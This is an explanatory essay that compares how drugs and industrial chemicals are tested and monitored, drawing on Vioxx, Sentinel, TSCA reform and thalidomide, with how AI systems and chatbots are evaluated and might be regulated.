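Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They multiplied how much rofecoxib people took by how often similar people have heart attacks without the drug and by how much the drug raises that risk. Mayor (2005) reported the estimate in *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* before the study appeared in print.

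Pharmacies had dispensed about 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. The published range fits an average of about 25 days' use per prescription, or 7.3 million person-years in total. The researchers used a normal rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. They took the drug's effect from Merck's trials, where the risk was twice normal at standard doses and five times normal at high doses.

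At the lower normal rate, high doses would cause 4 × 7.9 = 31.6 extra cases per 1,000 person-years, or about 41,000 in all. Standard doses would cause 7.9 extra cases per 1,000 person-years, or about 48,000 in all. The total of about 89,000 is close to the published minimum.

The result depends heavily on which relative risks are used. The last two rows of this table show the same calculation with the ratios from the Kaiser study itself.

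| Source of the relative risks | Standard dose | High dose | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's trials | 2 | 5 | 88,000–140,000 |
| Kaiser patients, compared with celecoxib users | 1.47 | 3.58 | about 49,000–76,000 |
| Kaiser patients, compared with people who had stopped taking painkillers | 1.23 | 3.00 | about 31,000–49,000 |

Prescrire, a French journal on medicines, reported an American estimate of about 30,000 cases, close to the bottom of this range. Ratios from trials are preferable because trials control better for confounding, but the fivefold figure is based on a small number of heart attacks in VIGOR, and its plausible range is 1.7 to 14. Tens of thousands of extra cases is a reasonable estimate, and Topol (2004) reached a similar one from APPROVe in *Failing the Public Health*, but the data don't support a much more precise figure.

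A much larger estimate ignores how long people took the drug. In APPROVe, about 16 more people per 1,000 had a heart attack or stroke with rofecoxib than with the placebo. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) note in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that this could mean 1.3 million extra events among the 80 million people who used rofecoxib worldwide. But APPROVe participants were in the trial for about two and a half years on average, and many ordinary patients took the drug for only weeks or months.

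### Why reports of side effects missed it

Suppose a million people take the painkiller rofecoxib for a year, and 8,000 of them would have had a heart attack without it. If the drug raises the risk by half, 12,000 will have one. No doctor can tell which patients make up the extra 4,000, so few will think to report the drug as a possible cause.

By contrast, if one person in the million would normally have liver failure and a drug causes 100 cases, almost every case is due to the drug. Spontaneous reports are therefore more useful for finding a rare harm than a common one, even when the common one injures far more people. On the day of the withdrawal, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre called this "a feature of any adverse event reporting system" that deals with very common events, according to Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004).

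The reports did contain some useful information. French researchers later went back through their country's reports and found that rofecoxib already had a disproportionate share of serious clotting events by the end of 2001, although by then they knew what to look for.

### Searching health records on demand

Graham and colleagues took years to plan, carry out and publish their study. The FDA can answer similar questions faster with its Sentinel system, which it built under a law passed after the Vioxx withdrawal. Participating insurers and hospitals keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA wants to compare two drugs, it sends each organisation the same program. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and returns the results, which the FDA combines. Most patient records never have to leave the organisation that holds them.

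Sentinel counts everyone who received a drug as well as those who fell ill, so it supplies the denominator that spontaneous reports lack. But it relies mainly on insurance claims, which hospitals submit to get paid. A claim seldom shows whether a patient smokes or bought aspirin at a supermarket. It shows that someone collected a prescription, but not whether they took the pills. Patients may also disappear from the data when they change insurers.

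Moslemzadeh and colleagues used old records to test whether such a system would have caught the cardiovascular risks of rofecoxib (Vioxx) sooner. They studied 3,218 British users of the drug who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. In a nested case-control analysis, people currently taking the drug had 1.18 times the risk of people who had stopped, and the difference became clear after three years of sales. In a case-crossover analysis, the ratio was 1.83 over the whole period. This second method could have detected the problem after two years, when the ratio was 3.94.

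The two-year result probably exaggerates the danger. Because rofecoxib was new, people were more likely to be taking it in any given month than some months earlier, whether or not they later had a heart attack. This alone would raise the ratio in a case-crossover study, especially in the early years, when use was growing fastest. The researchers acknowledge this bias, but they also cite a Danish study that used a related design with controls to correct for such trends. It found the link after only a year and a half, so the claim that health records could have given an earlier warning seems sound.

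Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found an even earlier signal. In a network of European health records, the ratio for heart attacks had reached 4.5 by the third quarter of 2000. This is well above the ratio later found in APPROVe at the standard dose, and differences in health between rofecoxib users and other people may explain some of it. An early signal like this justifies a careful study but can't reliably be used to estimate how many people were harmed.

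AI has no equivalent of Sentinel. Parikh and colleagues say that no nationally representative survey links people's use of AI to their health. As a first step, Tempest-Walters proposes that hospitals, banks and similar institutions record each exchange between a professional and an AI system in the same eight fields, including the system's recommendation and whether the professional overruled it. Another AI model would score how well the recommendation fits the evidence and the institution's rules. Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict what happens to patients or customers.

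### A study of chatbots and teenage depression

Parikh and colleagues outline a cohort study of whether regular chatbot use causes depression in teenagers.

| Part of the study | Their proposal |
|---|---|
| Participants | People aged 13 to 17 who have never had a diagnosis of depression |
| Exposure | Chatbot use over 12 months, from surveys and phone records |
| Outcome | A score of 11 or more on a standard depression questionnaire, or a doctor's diagnosis |
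| Possible confounders | Mental health at the start, family income and education, social media use, friendships |

The study would have to be large. If 10% of light users and 12% of heavy users became depressed within a year, researchers would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one teenager in ten were a heavy user, they would need to recruit about 23,000 in total.

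Confounding would be a serious problem because teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to a chatbot for comfort. Excluding those with a diagnosis would not fully solve this, since many depressed teenagers have never seen a doctor about it. It would also prevent researchers from learning about teenagers with past depression, who may be the most vulnerable to a bad influence. Researchers could ask about mood and chatbot use every month to see which changed first.

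Lonely teenagers may use chatbots more, so researchers should adjust for how many friends each participant had at the start. But if chatbot use then causes teenagers to see less of those friends, that loss is part of the harm, and adjusting for friendships at the end of the year would hide it.

The company may also replace the chatbot's model during the study, so researchers would need to record the model version at each survey. Even then, they would be estimating an average effect over many different conversations, because chatbots adapt to each user. Two teenagers who spend an hour a day with the same product may have very different conversations with it.

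### What trials of chatbots have found

Randomized trials avoid much of this confounding. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, while others spoke to a neutral or a more expressive voice. The researchers also assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

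People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial randomly assigned voices and topics, so it supports conclusions about their effects, which were mixed, but not about the effects of using the chatbot more. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

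In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave a specially built therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help, although people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which may make the treatment look more effective than it is. The researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, so the result may not apply to an ordinary chatbot that a teenager uses alone.

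In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to vary the strength of its relationship-seeking behaviour, which is roughly analogous to varying a dose. They ran trials with 3,532 people, assigning participants to different strengths at random. Attachment was greatest at moderate strengths, and a month of use brought no discernible improvement in participants' psychological or social health.

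These trials lasted about a month and studied adults. They could have found a large effect that appears quickly, but Parikh and colleagues ask about a year or more of use by teenagers. Assigning teenagers to a year of heavy chatbot use would be hard to justify ethically if researchers suspect it is harmful. A trial could instead offer some heavy users help to cut down.

### AI and jobs for young workers

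The best-known population study of AI so far concerns employment. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment in this group 19% below that of its peers.

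The 19% gap is a relative difference between the two groups, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. The same gap would appear if employment in exposed jobs stayed level while employment in the comparison group grew by about 23%. "Exposed" also has a weaker meaning here than in toxicology. It describes occupations whose tasks AI can perform or help with, whether or not a particular employer uses it.

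The main rival explanation is remote work. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners learn less when they rarely meet experienced colleagues. Employers may therefore have become less willing to hire graduates for these jobs. Remote work would then be a confounder, like age in the painkiller example, because it is linked to AI exposure and could reduce hiring on its own.

The Stanford researchers tested this in their 2025 study by looking only at exposed jobs that people can't do from home, and they still found the decline. The timing also points somewhat to AI as the cause, since remote work spread in 2020 and the decline began after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But employers may have taken a few years to notice that remote beginners were struggling, and interest rates were rising at about the same time. Remote work probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but that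 doesn't show how much of it AI caused. Records of which employers adopted AI, and when, would be more informative than another year of data on occupations.

### When one person's use affects others

All the comparisons so far assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else. This assumption is usually reasonable for a painkiller, because taking one doesn't change your neighbour's risk of a heart attack. It often fails for AI. Epidemiologists call this problem interference.

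In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, half start using chatbots and spend less time with their friends. The risk of depression rises from 10% to 14% among users and from 10% to 12% among non-users, who see less of their friends as a result. Chatbots have therefore caused 30 cases, including 10 among pupils who never used one. A researcher who compares users with non-users will find a difference of two percentage points and attribute only 10 cases to chatbots. Comparing whole schools would reveal all 30, because 13% of pupils would be depressed at this school and 10% at a similar school without chatbots.

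Interference can also make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and AI causes 50 of them to move from exposed jobs to the others. The exposed jobs will then have 950 workers and the others 1,050, a gap of about 9.5%, although nobody is unemployed. Part of the gap in the Stanford data could arise this way.

Finding anyone unexposed is also difficult, because even people who never use a chatbot have some ambient exposure to AI. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described an extreme version of this problem in 1985. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he pointed out, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would lead us to believe that the disease was genetic. People who don't use chatbots also tend to be older and less educated than users, which makes them a poor comparison group.

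### Staggered releases and changes of policy

When a product reaches different places at different times, researchers can use the places still without it as a partial comparison group. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared surveys of students at colleges that already had Facebook with surveys at colleges that did not yet have it, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Because the study compared whole colleges, it included effects on students who did not join.

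Policy changes can serve the same purpose. In November 2025, Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. Suppose the share of users aged 16 and 17 with symptoms of depression then fell from 30% to 26%, while the share among users aged 18 and 19, whom the rule didn't affect, fell from 30% to 29%. The smaller fall among the older users suggests that the younger group's share would have fallen by one percentage point without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a fall of three percentage points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

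The estimate is right only if the two age groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If school exams ended that month for the younger group, that might have improved their mood. Some teenagers would also lie about their age or switch to another chatbot, so the three points would measure the effect of the company's rule. The effect of giving up chatbots altogether could be larger.

AI companies could make such studies much more reliable by choosing at random which regions get a new feature first. They often release products in stages anyway, so this would add little work. They would also need to leave enough time between stages. If every region has the feature within six months, the comparison cannot detect a harm that takes a year to develop, because no region will still be without the feature when the harm appears.

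## How the two fields divide effort among the stages

Toxicologists know much more about what chemicals do to laboratory animals than about how much of those chemicals people take in. An EPA database has some toxicity information on roughly 100,000 chemicals. It also has exposure information for fewer than a fifth of these, but most of that is of limited use, such as the amount industry produces. It has measured concentrations in water for only about 1,150 chemicals, in soil for 788 and in air for 670. Arnot and colleagues likewise report that monitoring data exist for only 1–2% of the chemicals with some toxicity data.

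The hazard data have gaps too. *The Toxicity Data Landscape for Environmental Chemicals* (Judson, Richard and colleagues, 2008) covers 9,912 chemicals that the EPA was considering for screening, mainly pesticide ingredients and industrial chemicals made in large amounts. About two-thirds had at least a limited toxicity summary, but only about a quarter had an assessment in a carefully checked database such as IRIS.

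### The American chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals but not medicines, food or pesticides. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when Congress passed it, and the law let companies keep selling them without new tests. Before the EPA could order a company to test one of these chemicals, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were exposed to a lot of it. To show either, the EPA usually needed data that the company did not have to provide, a situation that Wilson and Schwarzman (2009) call a "logical paralysis" in *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*.

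In the first 15 years, the EPA reviewed about 1,200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or 2%, although it thought about 16,000 could be of concern. At 80 a year, it would have needed 200 years to review those 16,000 and 775 years to review all 62,000.

The law also gave companies a reason not to look for problems. A manufacturer that learned of a new hazard had to tell the EPA, but it had no general duty to investigate.

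In 1997 the EPA started a voluntary programme to collect basic data on the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. About 3,000 such chemicals accounted for more than 99% of the total volume. According to Wilson and Schwarzman, much of the data that companies sent was late, incomplete or of poor quality.

Restricting a chemical was even harder than getting data on it. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most products containing asbestos and issued it in 1989, but a court overturned it in 1991. According to Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, the agency issued only one final, enforceable rule on an existing chemical in the law's first 40 years.

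### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote the law in June 2016. The EPA now has to evaluate existing chemicals by fixed deadlines, and it can order tests for an evaluation without first showing that a chemical may be risky. It must also make a finding on every new chemical that a company proposes to sell. This requirement increased its workload about fivefold, according to a report summarised in Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*.

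The reform still doesn't require a minimum set of tests for a new chemical. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (Woodruff, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) explains that the manufacturer has to hand over the information it already has, and the EPA can then ask for more. The European Union's REACH regulation, by contrast, makes companies generate data on toxicity and exposure.

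The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the EPA defined the scope of its first ten evaluations on time but finished nearly all the later steps late. GAO also found that between 2017 and 2022 the agency typically met its deadlines for reviewing new chemicals less than 10% of the time.

The solvent 1-bromopropane shows how long it can take to regulate one chemical. According to the EPA's list, the agency began evaluating it in December 2016, finished in August 2020 and proposed a rule in July 2024. In mid-2026 it had still not issued the final rule, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). A court had also ordered the EPA to complete ten other evaluations by the end of the year. The agency was unlikely to order more tests until it had reviewed studies that companies must submit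 in 2027.

Finished evaluations can have weak exposure estimates. Woodruff and colleagues criticise the first ten evaluations for assuming that workers wore adequate protective equipment. The EPA's own peer reviewers called this assumption scientifically unjustified. A worker without gloves or a mask could receive a much higher dose than estimated.

People disagree about what is delaying the EPA's reviews of new chemicals. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, the former EPA official Michal Freedhoff said that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year. Richard Engler, who spoke for an industry coalition, blamed the delays on vague terms in the law, not missing data. He said these terms led the EPA to find that most new chemicals might pose an unreasonable risk (*National Law Review's Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review (2026)*).

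Courts can also undo years of work. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride and the risk finding behind it, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For October 2026* (2026). The reform removed the worst legal obstacle to getting data, but the EPA still completes only a few evaluations at a time.

### Thalidomide and testing before approval

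Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. In the early 1960s Senator Estes Kefauver was campaigning against high drug prices, but his hearings seemed unlikely to change the law, according to *New Rules for New Drugs*. Then news broke that thalidomide, which doctors in Europe had prescribed widely, was linked to birth defects. The link became clear while Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, was delaying the drug's approval in the United States because of reports of nerve damage.

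Some American doctors gave thalidomide to patients experimentally, and 17 American babies had birth defects as a result, according to Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023). In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective. Thalidomide also led to stricter controls on how companies tested drugs in people.

This was an odd response, because thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, a Cato Institute critique of the FDA, quotes two drug researchers who say that even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. The rodent strain that could have revealed the damage was not commonly used, and an average-sized trial might have missed such a rare harm to newborns.

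A harm can look rare in a trial even if it is common among the people at risk. Thalidomide injured a large share of the babies whose mothers took it at the sensitive stage of pregnancy, but few participants in a trial would have been at that stage. Adding more participants of the usual kind would therefore have done little to reveal the harm.

The 1962 law led to much more work before approval. CEI's *Deadly Overcaution* reports that the FDA's average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to 30 months in 1967, and that companies did more testing before they applied. According to Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, the cost of developing each approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $413 million in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation. Both sources oppose this kind of regulation, but the direction of the change is plausible. The law is unlikely to explain the whole increase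 in cost, since companies may also have been trying to treat harder diseases.

Much of the effort before approval goes into phase 3. In the round numbers used earlier, about 90% of the people who take a drug in trials (3,000 of 3,330) do so in phase 3. This share is only a rough guide to spending, because it leaves out laboratory and animal work, and volunteers in early trials may need closer monitoring. Still, phase 3 trials are very expensive to run and analyse, according to the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter in Microsoft's 2025 podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*.

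### Vioxx and testing after approval

The Vioxx case shifted some of the effort to the years after approval. Before 2007, the FDA could usually only ask a company for further studies of an approved drug. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of that year let the agency require such studies when it had evidence of a possible serious risk, order changes to a drug's label, and fine companies that did not comply. The act also required the agency to build the system of linked health records that became Sentinel.

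The act requires the FDA to consider cheaper methods first. Suppose the agency suspects that a painkiller causes heart attacks. It must consider whether side-effect reports and its health-record system can answer the question. If they can't, it may require the company to do a study, for instance by following patients who already take the drug. It may require a new clinical trial only if such a study would not be enough.

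The FDA has less leverage over postmarket studies than over phase 3 trials. A company usually can't sell its drug until it finishes phase 3, but it can keep selling if it falls behind on a postmarket study. It may prefer the delay if it fears a bad result. The agency could threaten to withdraw the drug, but withdrawal would also hurt patients who rely on it.

This matters more as the FDA approves drugs on less evidence. Carpenter explains that the agency may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. He is open to such approvals but says they need some follow-up. Without it, doctors may keep prescribing a drug that shrinks tumours without prolonging life.

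### The power to refuse approval

Drug companies produce so much test data mainly because they can't sell a drug without it. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, call this approval regulation. The government sets the minimum experiments a company must run and can block the product if the results aren't good enough. Benamouzig and Carpenter argue that this power underlies a vast worldwide system of drug experiments.

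The FDA doesn't run the trials. Carpenter says that without the agency's veto, companies would run fewer randomized trials and the evidence would probably be weaker. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports Amy Kapczynski's similar view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

We can't observe how medicine would have developed without the FDA, but we can compare pesticides with industrial chemicals, which the EPA regulates under different laws. Woodruff and colleagues note that pesticide makers have to supply extensive scientific data, including toxicity tests. When the EPA began a programme to predict toxicity from quick laboratory tests, it needed well-studied chemicals to check the predictions against. Most of the first 309 it chose were active ingredients of pesticides.

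The comparison is imperfect because pesticides are meant to kill living things, which gives regulators more reason to demand tests. The power to approve products also doesn't guarantee good data. Woodruff and colleagues complain that the EPA often waives toxicity tests for pesticides and relies on industry-funded studies.

### Tiered testing

Regulators have tens of thousands of chemicals to study and can't fully test each one. In tiered testing, they run cheap tests on many chemicals and save the expensive tests for the chemicals that look most worrying. Judson and colleagues say full animal testing can cost millions of dollars and take two to three years per chemical. The EPA programme they describe would run hundreds of quick tests on each chemical and use the results to choose which to study in more detail.

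For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 chemicals are seriously toxic, and animal tests cost $2 million per chemical. Testing them all would cost $20 billion. A quick test might flag 80% of the toxic chemicals and 10% of the harmless ones. Animal tests on only the flagged chemicals, 400 toxic and 950 harmless, would cost $2.7 billion, plus the cost of the quick tests.

The saving is large, but the quick test has missed 100 toxic chemicals. Because of such misses, Woodruff and colleagues want regulators to use quick tests to find hazards but never to rule them out. If regulators followed that advice strictly, they would treat the 8,650 unflagged chemicals as untested rather than safe. Companies could not advertise these chemicals as safe, and the EPA could return to them later.

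Regulators can also sort chemicals using data they already have. *A Decision Analytic Approach to Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization* (Mitchell, Pabon and colleagues, 2013) describes how the EPA chose priorities for risk assessment. The agency started with 1,235 chemicals that had at least one warning sign, such as evidence that they cause cancer or their presence in children's products. It removed those that the law didn't cover or that seemed unlikely to be very harmful, which left 345. It then scored these on hazard, exposure and how much they persist in the environment or build up in living things, and selected 83.

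When the EPA lacked the data to score a chemical, it put the chemical on a separate list for further research. But a chemical that nobody had studied would seldom have been among the 1,235 in the first place.

### Whether to rank chemicals by exposure first

Mitchell and colleagues propose ranking chemicals by how likely people are to come into contact with them. Their method gives each chemical one score for properties such as how long it lasts in soil and how much it builds up in the body, and another for its life from factory to waste, including how consumers use it. Experts can supply estimates where data are missing. The researchers tried the method on 51 chemicals.

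The case for this approach is mainly practical. Calculating an exposure score takes far less time than running a two-year animal study, and the score can help decide which chemicals to test in animals. Exposure matters to that choice because a fairly toxic ingredient in shampoo may harm more people than a very toxic chemical that never leaves a sealed factory pipe.

Richard Denison, a scientist at the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, objects that exposure data are too poor for this. In *Over-Exposed*, he points out that laboratories have internationally agreed methods for most hazard tests but nothing comparable for exposure. Companies hold most of the exposure data and have an interest in showing that exposure is low. Even they often don't know what their customers do with a chemical.

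Denison gives two examples of estimates that proved wrong. When American researchers measured a phthalate called DBP in people's bodies, the highest levels were about ten times an earlier estimate, which had relied on industry data and expert judgement. Because certain flame retardants don't evaporate or dissolve easily, experts had expected them to stay inside products such as computer cases and furniture foam, but levels in people rose dramatically over two decades.

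A comparison reported by Mitchell and colleagues supports his case. The EPA tested several exposure models on about 50 well-studied chemicals, and the models ranked them quite differently. The rankings depended on choices such as which sources of exposure a model included and whether it used actual emissions. Rankings of poorly studied chemicals are unlikely to be more reliable.

Denison accepts that good evidence of exposure is a reason to give a chemical priority, but he objects to treating a lack of evidence as a reason to set the chemical aside. This seems right, and a regulator can still use exposure to decide what to test first, as long as it eventually tests the rest. At 80 reviews a year, though, a chemical near the bottom of a list of 62,000 would in effect be exempt.

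A regulator could reduce this problem by testing some low-ranked chemicals at random each year. If 10 of 100 turned out to be widespread in people's blood, the regulator would know the ranking was missing many important exposures.

### Which uncertainty to reduce first

A simple calculation can help an assessor decide which measurements would most improve a risk estimate. Suppose the estimate is the product of three factors: how potent a chemical is, how much of it people take in, and how sensitive they are to it. The assessor describes the uncertainty in each factor by its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means that the true value is typically within about a factor of ten of the estimated value. In this example, the standard deviations are invented: 0.5 for potency, 2 for intake and 1 for sensitivity.

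Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors are independent, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

0.5² + 2² + 1² = 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25

Intake accounts for 4 of the total variance of 5.25, or about 76%. Sensitivity accounts for 19% and potency for 5%. The table shows what the assessor would gain by halving the standard deviation of one factor.

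| Factor the assessor measures better | Standard deviation of the result | 95% range around the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | A factor of about 31,000 either way |
| Potency | 2.25 | A factor of about 26,000 |
| Sensitivity | 2.12 | A factor of about 14,000 |
| Intake | 1.50 | A factor of about 870 |

Better animal tests would barely improve this estimate. Real uncertainties can be similarly uneven. In the exposure model of Arnot and colleagues, a typical emissions figure could be wrong by a factor of 500, and the figure for how readily a chemical moves from water into fat by a factor of ten. If the result depended equally on both, emissions would contribute about seven times as much variance.

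Reducing the largest source of variance isn't always the best use of money. Measuring intake might cost a hundred times as much as a better animal test. And if even the low end of the risk estimate is far above the acceptable level, the regulator can act without measuring anything more.

Sometimes one factor is so close to zero that the others no longer matter. If people take in so little of a chemical that it would be harmless even if it were as toxic as the worst poison known, an animal test can't change the decision. But the assessor needs to be confident that the intake is low. Suppose the best estimate of intake is a thousandth of the harmful dose. If the standard deviation is 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the chance that the true intake exceeds the harmful dose is about one in a billion, but it rises to about 7% if the standard deviation is 2.

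The factor also has to stay near zero, and a new use, such as spraying glyphosate just before harvest, can change it.

### How AI evaluators divide their effort

AI evaluators have put most of their effort into testing models in isolation. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of evaluations up to December 2023. Fewer than 6% of those evaluations took account of how people interact with the system and fewer than 10% considered its wider context, so more than 84% did neither.

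This count is almost three years old. Researchers have since run the laboratory trial with novices and the month-long trials of chatbots described earlier, and OpenAI has compared its predictions with what happened after release. The shares may have risen, but developers have also published many new benchmarks.

A count of evaluations is also a poor measure of effort, because an eight-week trial with 153 people and a list of exam questions each count as one. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for access to the commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips for the others. They consider this expensive because researchers could run older benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. It is still far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies spend on each approved drug.

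When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, the result rarely gives much confidence that the ability is close to zero, for the reasons given earlier. If it did, the concentration on capability would make sense, because nobody would need to know how often the model tried to use that ability.

Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to measure what happens in real use, and misinformation is one of their examples. Testers can check whether a model's answers are true, but researchers need a study with human participants to learn whether people believe the false ones. To learn how far the false answers spread, researchers have to look at the websites and other systems through which people share them. Since nobody can study every use of a general-purpose model, Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk uses such as medicine and law, or with the most vulnerable people.

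They also want evaluators to use evidence gathered after release to improve pre-release tests. For example, if a model writes code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply, a benchmark that checks only whether the code runs would miss the problem. Once monitoring reveals it, testers can add a measure of how easy the code is to understand. Drug regulators already do this. The FDA's reports on medical devices included failures that affected some racial groups, and those failures led to new guidance on whom companies should include in their trials.

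Their remaining recommendation is to invest in institutions, shared tools and common standards. They say that model cards, a standard form for describing models, led more developers to report results separately for different groups of people. This is encouraging, but filling in a form costs much less than a year-long study of users, and a company can more easily decline the study.

Weidinger and colleagues say little about who could make a company do such a study. The EPA's voluntary programme suggests that asking may not be enough. Fines may not be enough either, because large technology companies often treat them as a routine cost, according to the AI Now Institute. A regulator would have more influence if it could delay a model's release until it received the study, as the FDA can with drugs. The public might then wait longer for useful models, as patients waited longer for new medicines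 after 1962.

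## Where the comparison fails for AI systems

A regulator that could delay a model's release would still have to decide what the test results prove. The FDA can rely on a drug trial for years because patients take the same compound that the trial tested, and the compound does not react to being tested. Neither is true of AI models. Other differences from drugs and chemicals also weaken the evidence from each stage of testing.

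### Models change after the tests

Aspirin's formula doesn't change, so researchers can combine a report of a patient's reaction in 2026 with data from a 1990 trial. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients only because those patients took a comparable product. An AI company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year. Its customers can change the model further by training it on their own data or connecting it to new tools.

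This causes the most trouble after release, when researchers try to count harms. Suppose a regulator needs three reports of a harm before it investigates. A drug that causes one reported case a month will reach three in three months. If a company replaces its AI model every month, each version may be gone before it reaches three, even though the harm continues. Long studies have a similar problem. Parikh and colleagues note that the most rigorous experiments on how AI affects people used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

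Medicine has some experience with products that change. Experts at the World Health Organization recommend new strains for the influenza vaccine every year. Manufacturers substitute the new strains without changing the rest of the process, and regulators usually accept the updated vaccine without another large trial.

Approving a change in advance can go wrong. Before the 2009 swine flu pandemic, European regulators approved a vaccine called Pandemrix based on tests with a bird flu strain, and they let its maker substitute the swine flu strain when the pandemic began. Researchers in Finland and Sweden later linked the vaccine to narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. Advance approval saved time in an emergency, but only monitoring after release could reveal such a rare harm.

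The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans that the company never uses for training. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply again.

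A chatbot developer could make a similar agreement to repeat certain tests after every update and to fully evaluate every newly trained model. The agreement should require the developer to compare each version with both the previous version and the one the regulator originally approved. Otherwise, if each update is allowed to lower a safety score by one percentage point, ten updates could lower it by ten.

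Such a plan would not bind customers who modify the model themselves. The plan also needs a score that reflects how safely the product performs its task. The maker of the stroke software can choose a sensible score because the software has only one task, but a chatbot has thousands.

### General-purpose systems have no stated use

The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease and group of patients. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but researchers can still choose which patients to study and what to measure based on the approved use. Weidinger and colleagues explain that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended. Evaluators then end up with vague targets such as "general intelligence", from which they can learn little about how well a system performs any particular task.

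The lack of a stated use mainly affects exposure assessment. An assessor who doesn't know what people will do with a system can't estimate how often they will do it or who will be affected.

Industrial chemicals have the same problem, and regulators deal with it by assessing each use separately. American law requires the EPA to consider the uses of a chemical that are "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen". A solvent might strip paint, clean metal parts and dissolve glue, so the assessor estimates exposure for each of those uses. In Europe, a business that wants to use a chemical in a way its supplier has not assessed generally has to assess that use itself or ask the supplier to do so.

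Lawmakers could put a similar duty on a company that turns a general-purpose model into a medical adviser. Carpenter and Ezell warn that such companies may have less expertise than the model's developer and may lack access to important information about the model. The duty would therefore work only if the developer also had to share what it knew.

In the Microsoft project that included Benamouzig and Carpenter, experts on genome editing and nanoscience said risk thresholds were hard to set in the abstract. The risks became easier to assess once someone had applied the technology to a particular purpose.

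Assessing an AI model this way would cost more than assessing a chemical, because each use of the model may need its own set of hazard tests. One set of animal tests covers every use of a solvent, but a model can do a different kind of harm in each use. For example, testing whether it gives bad advice about medicines shows little about whether it will delete a programmer's files.

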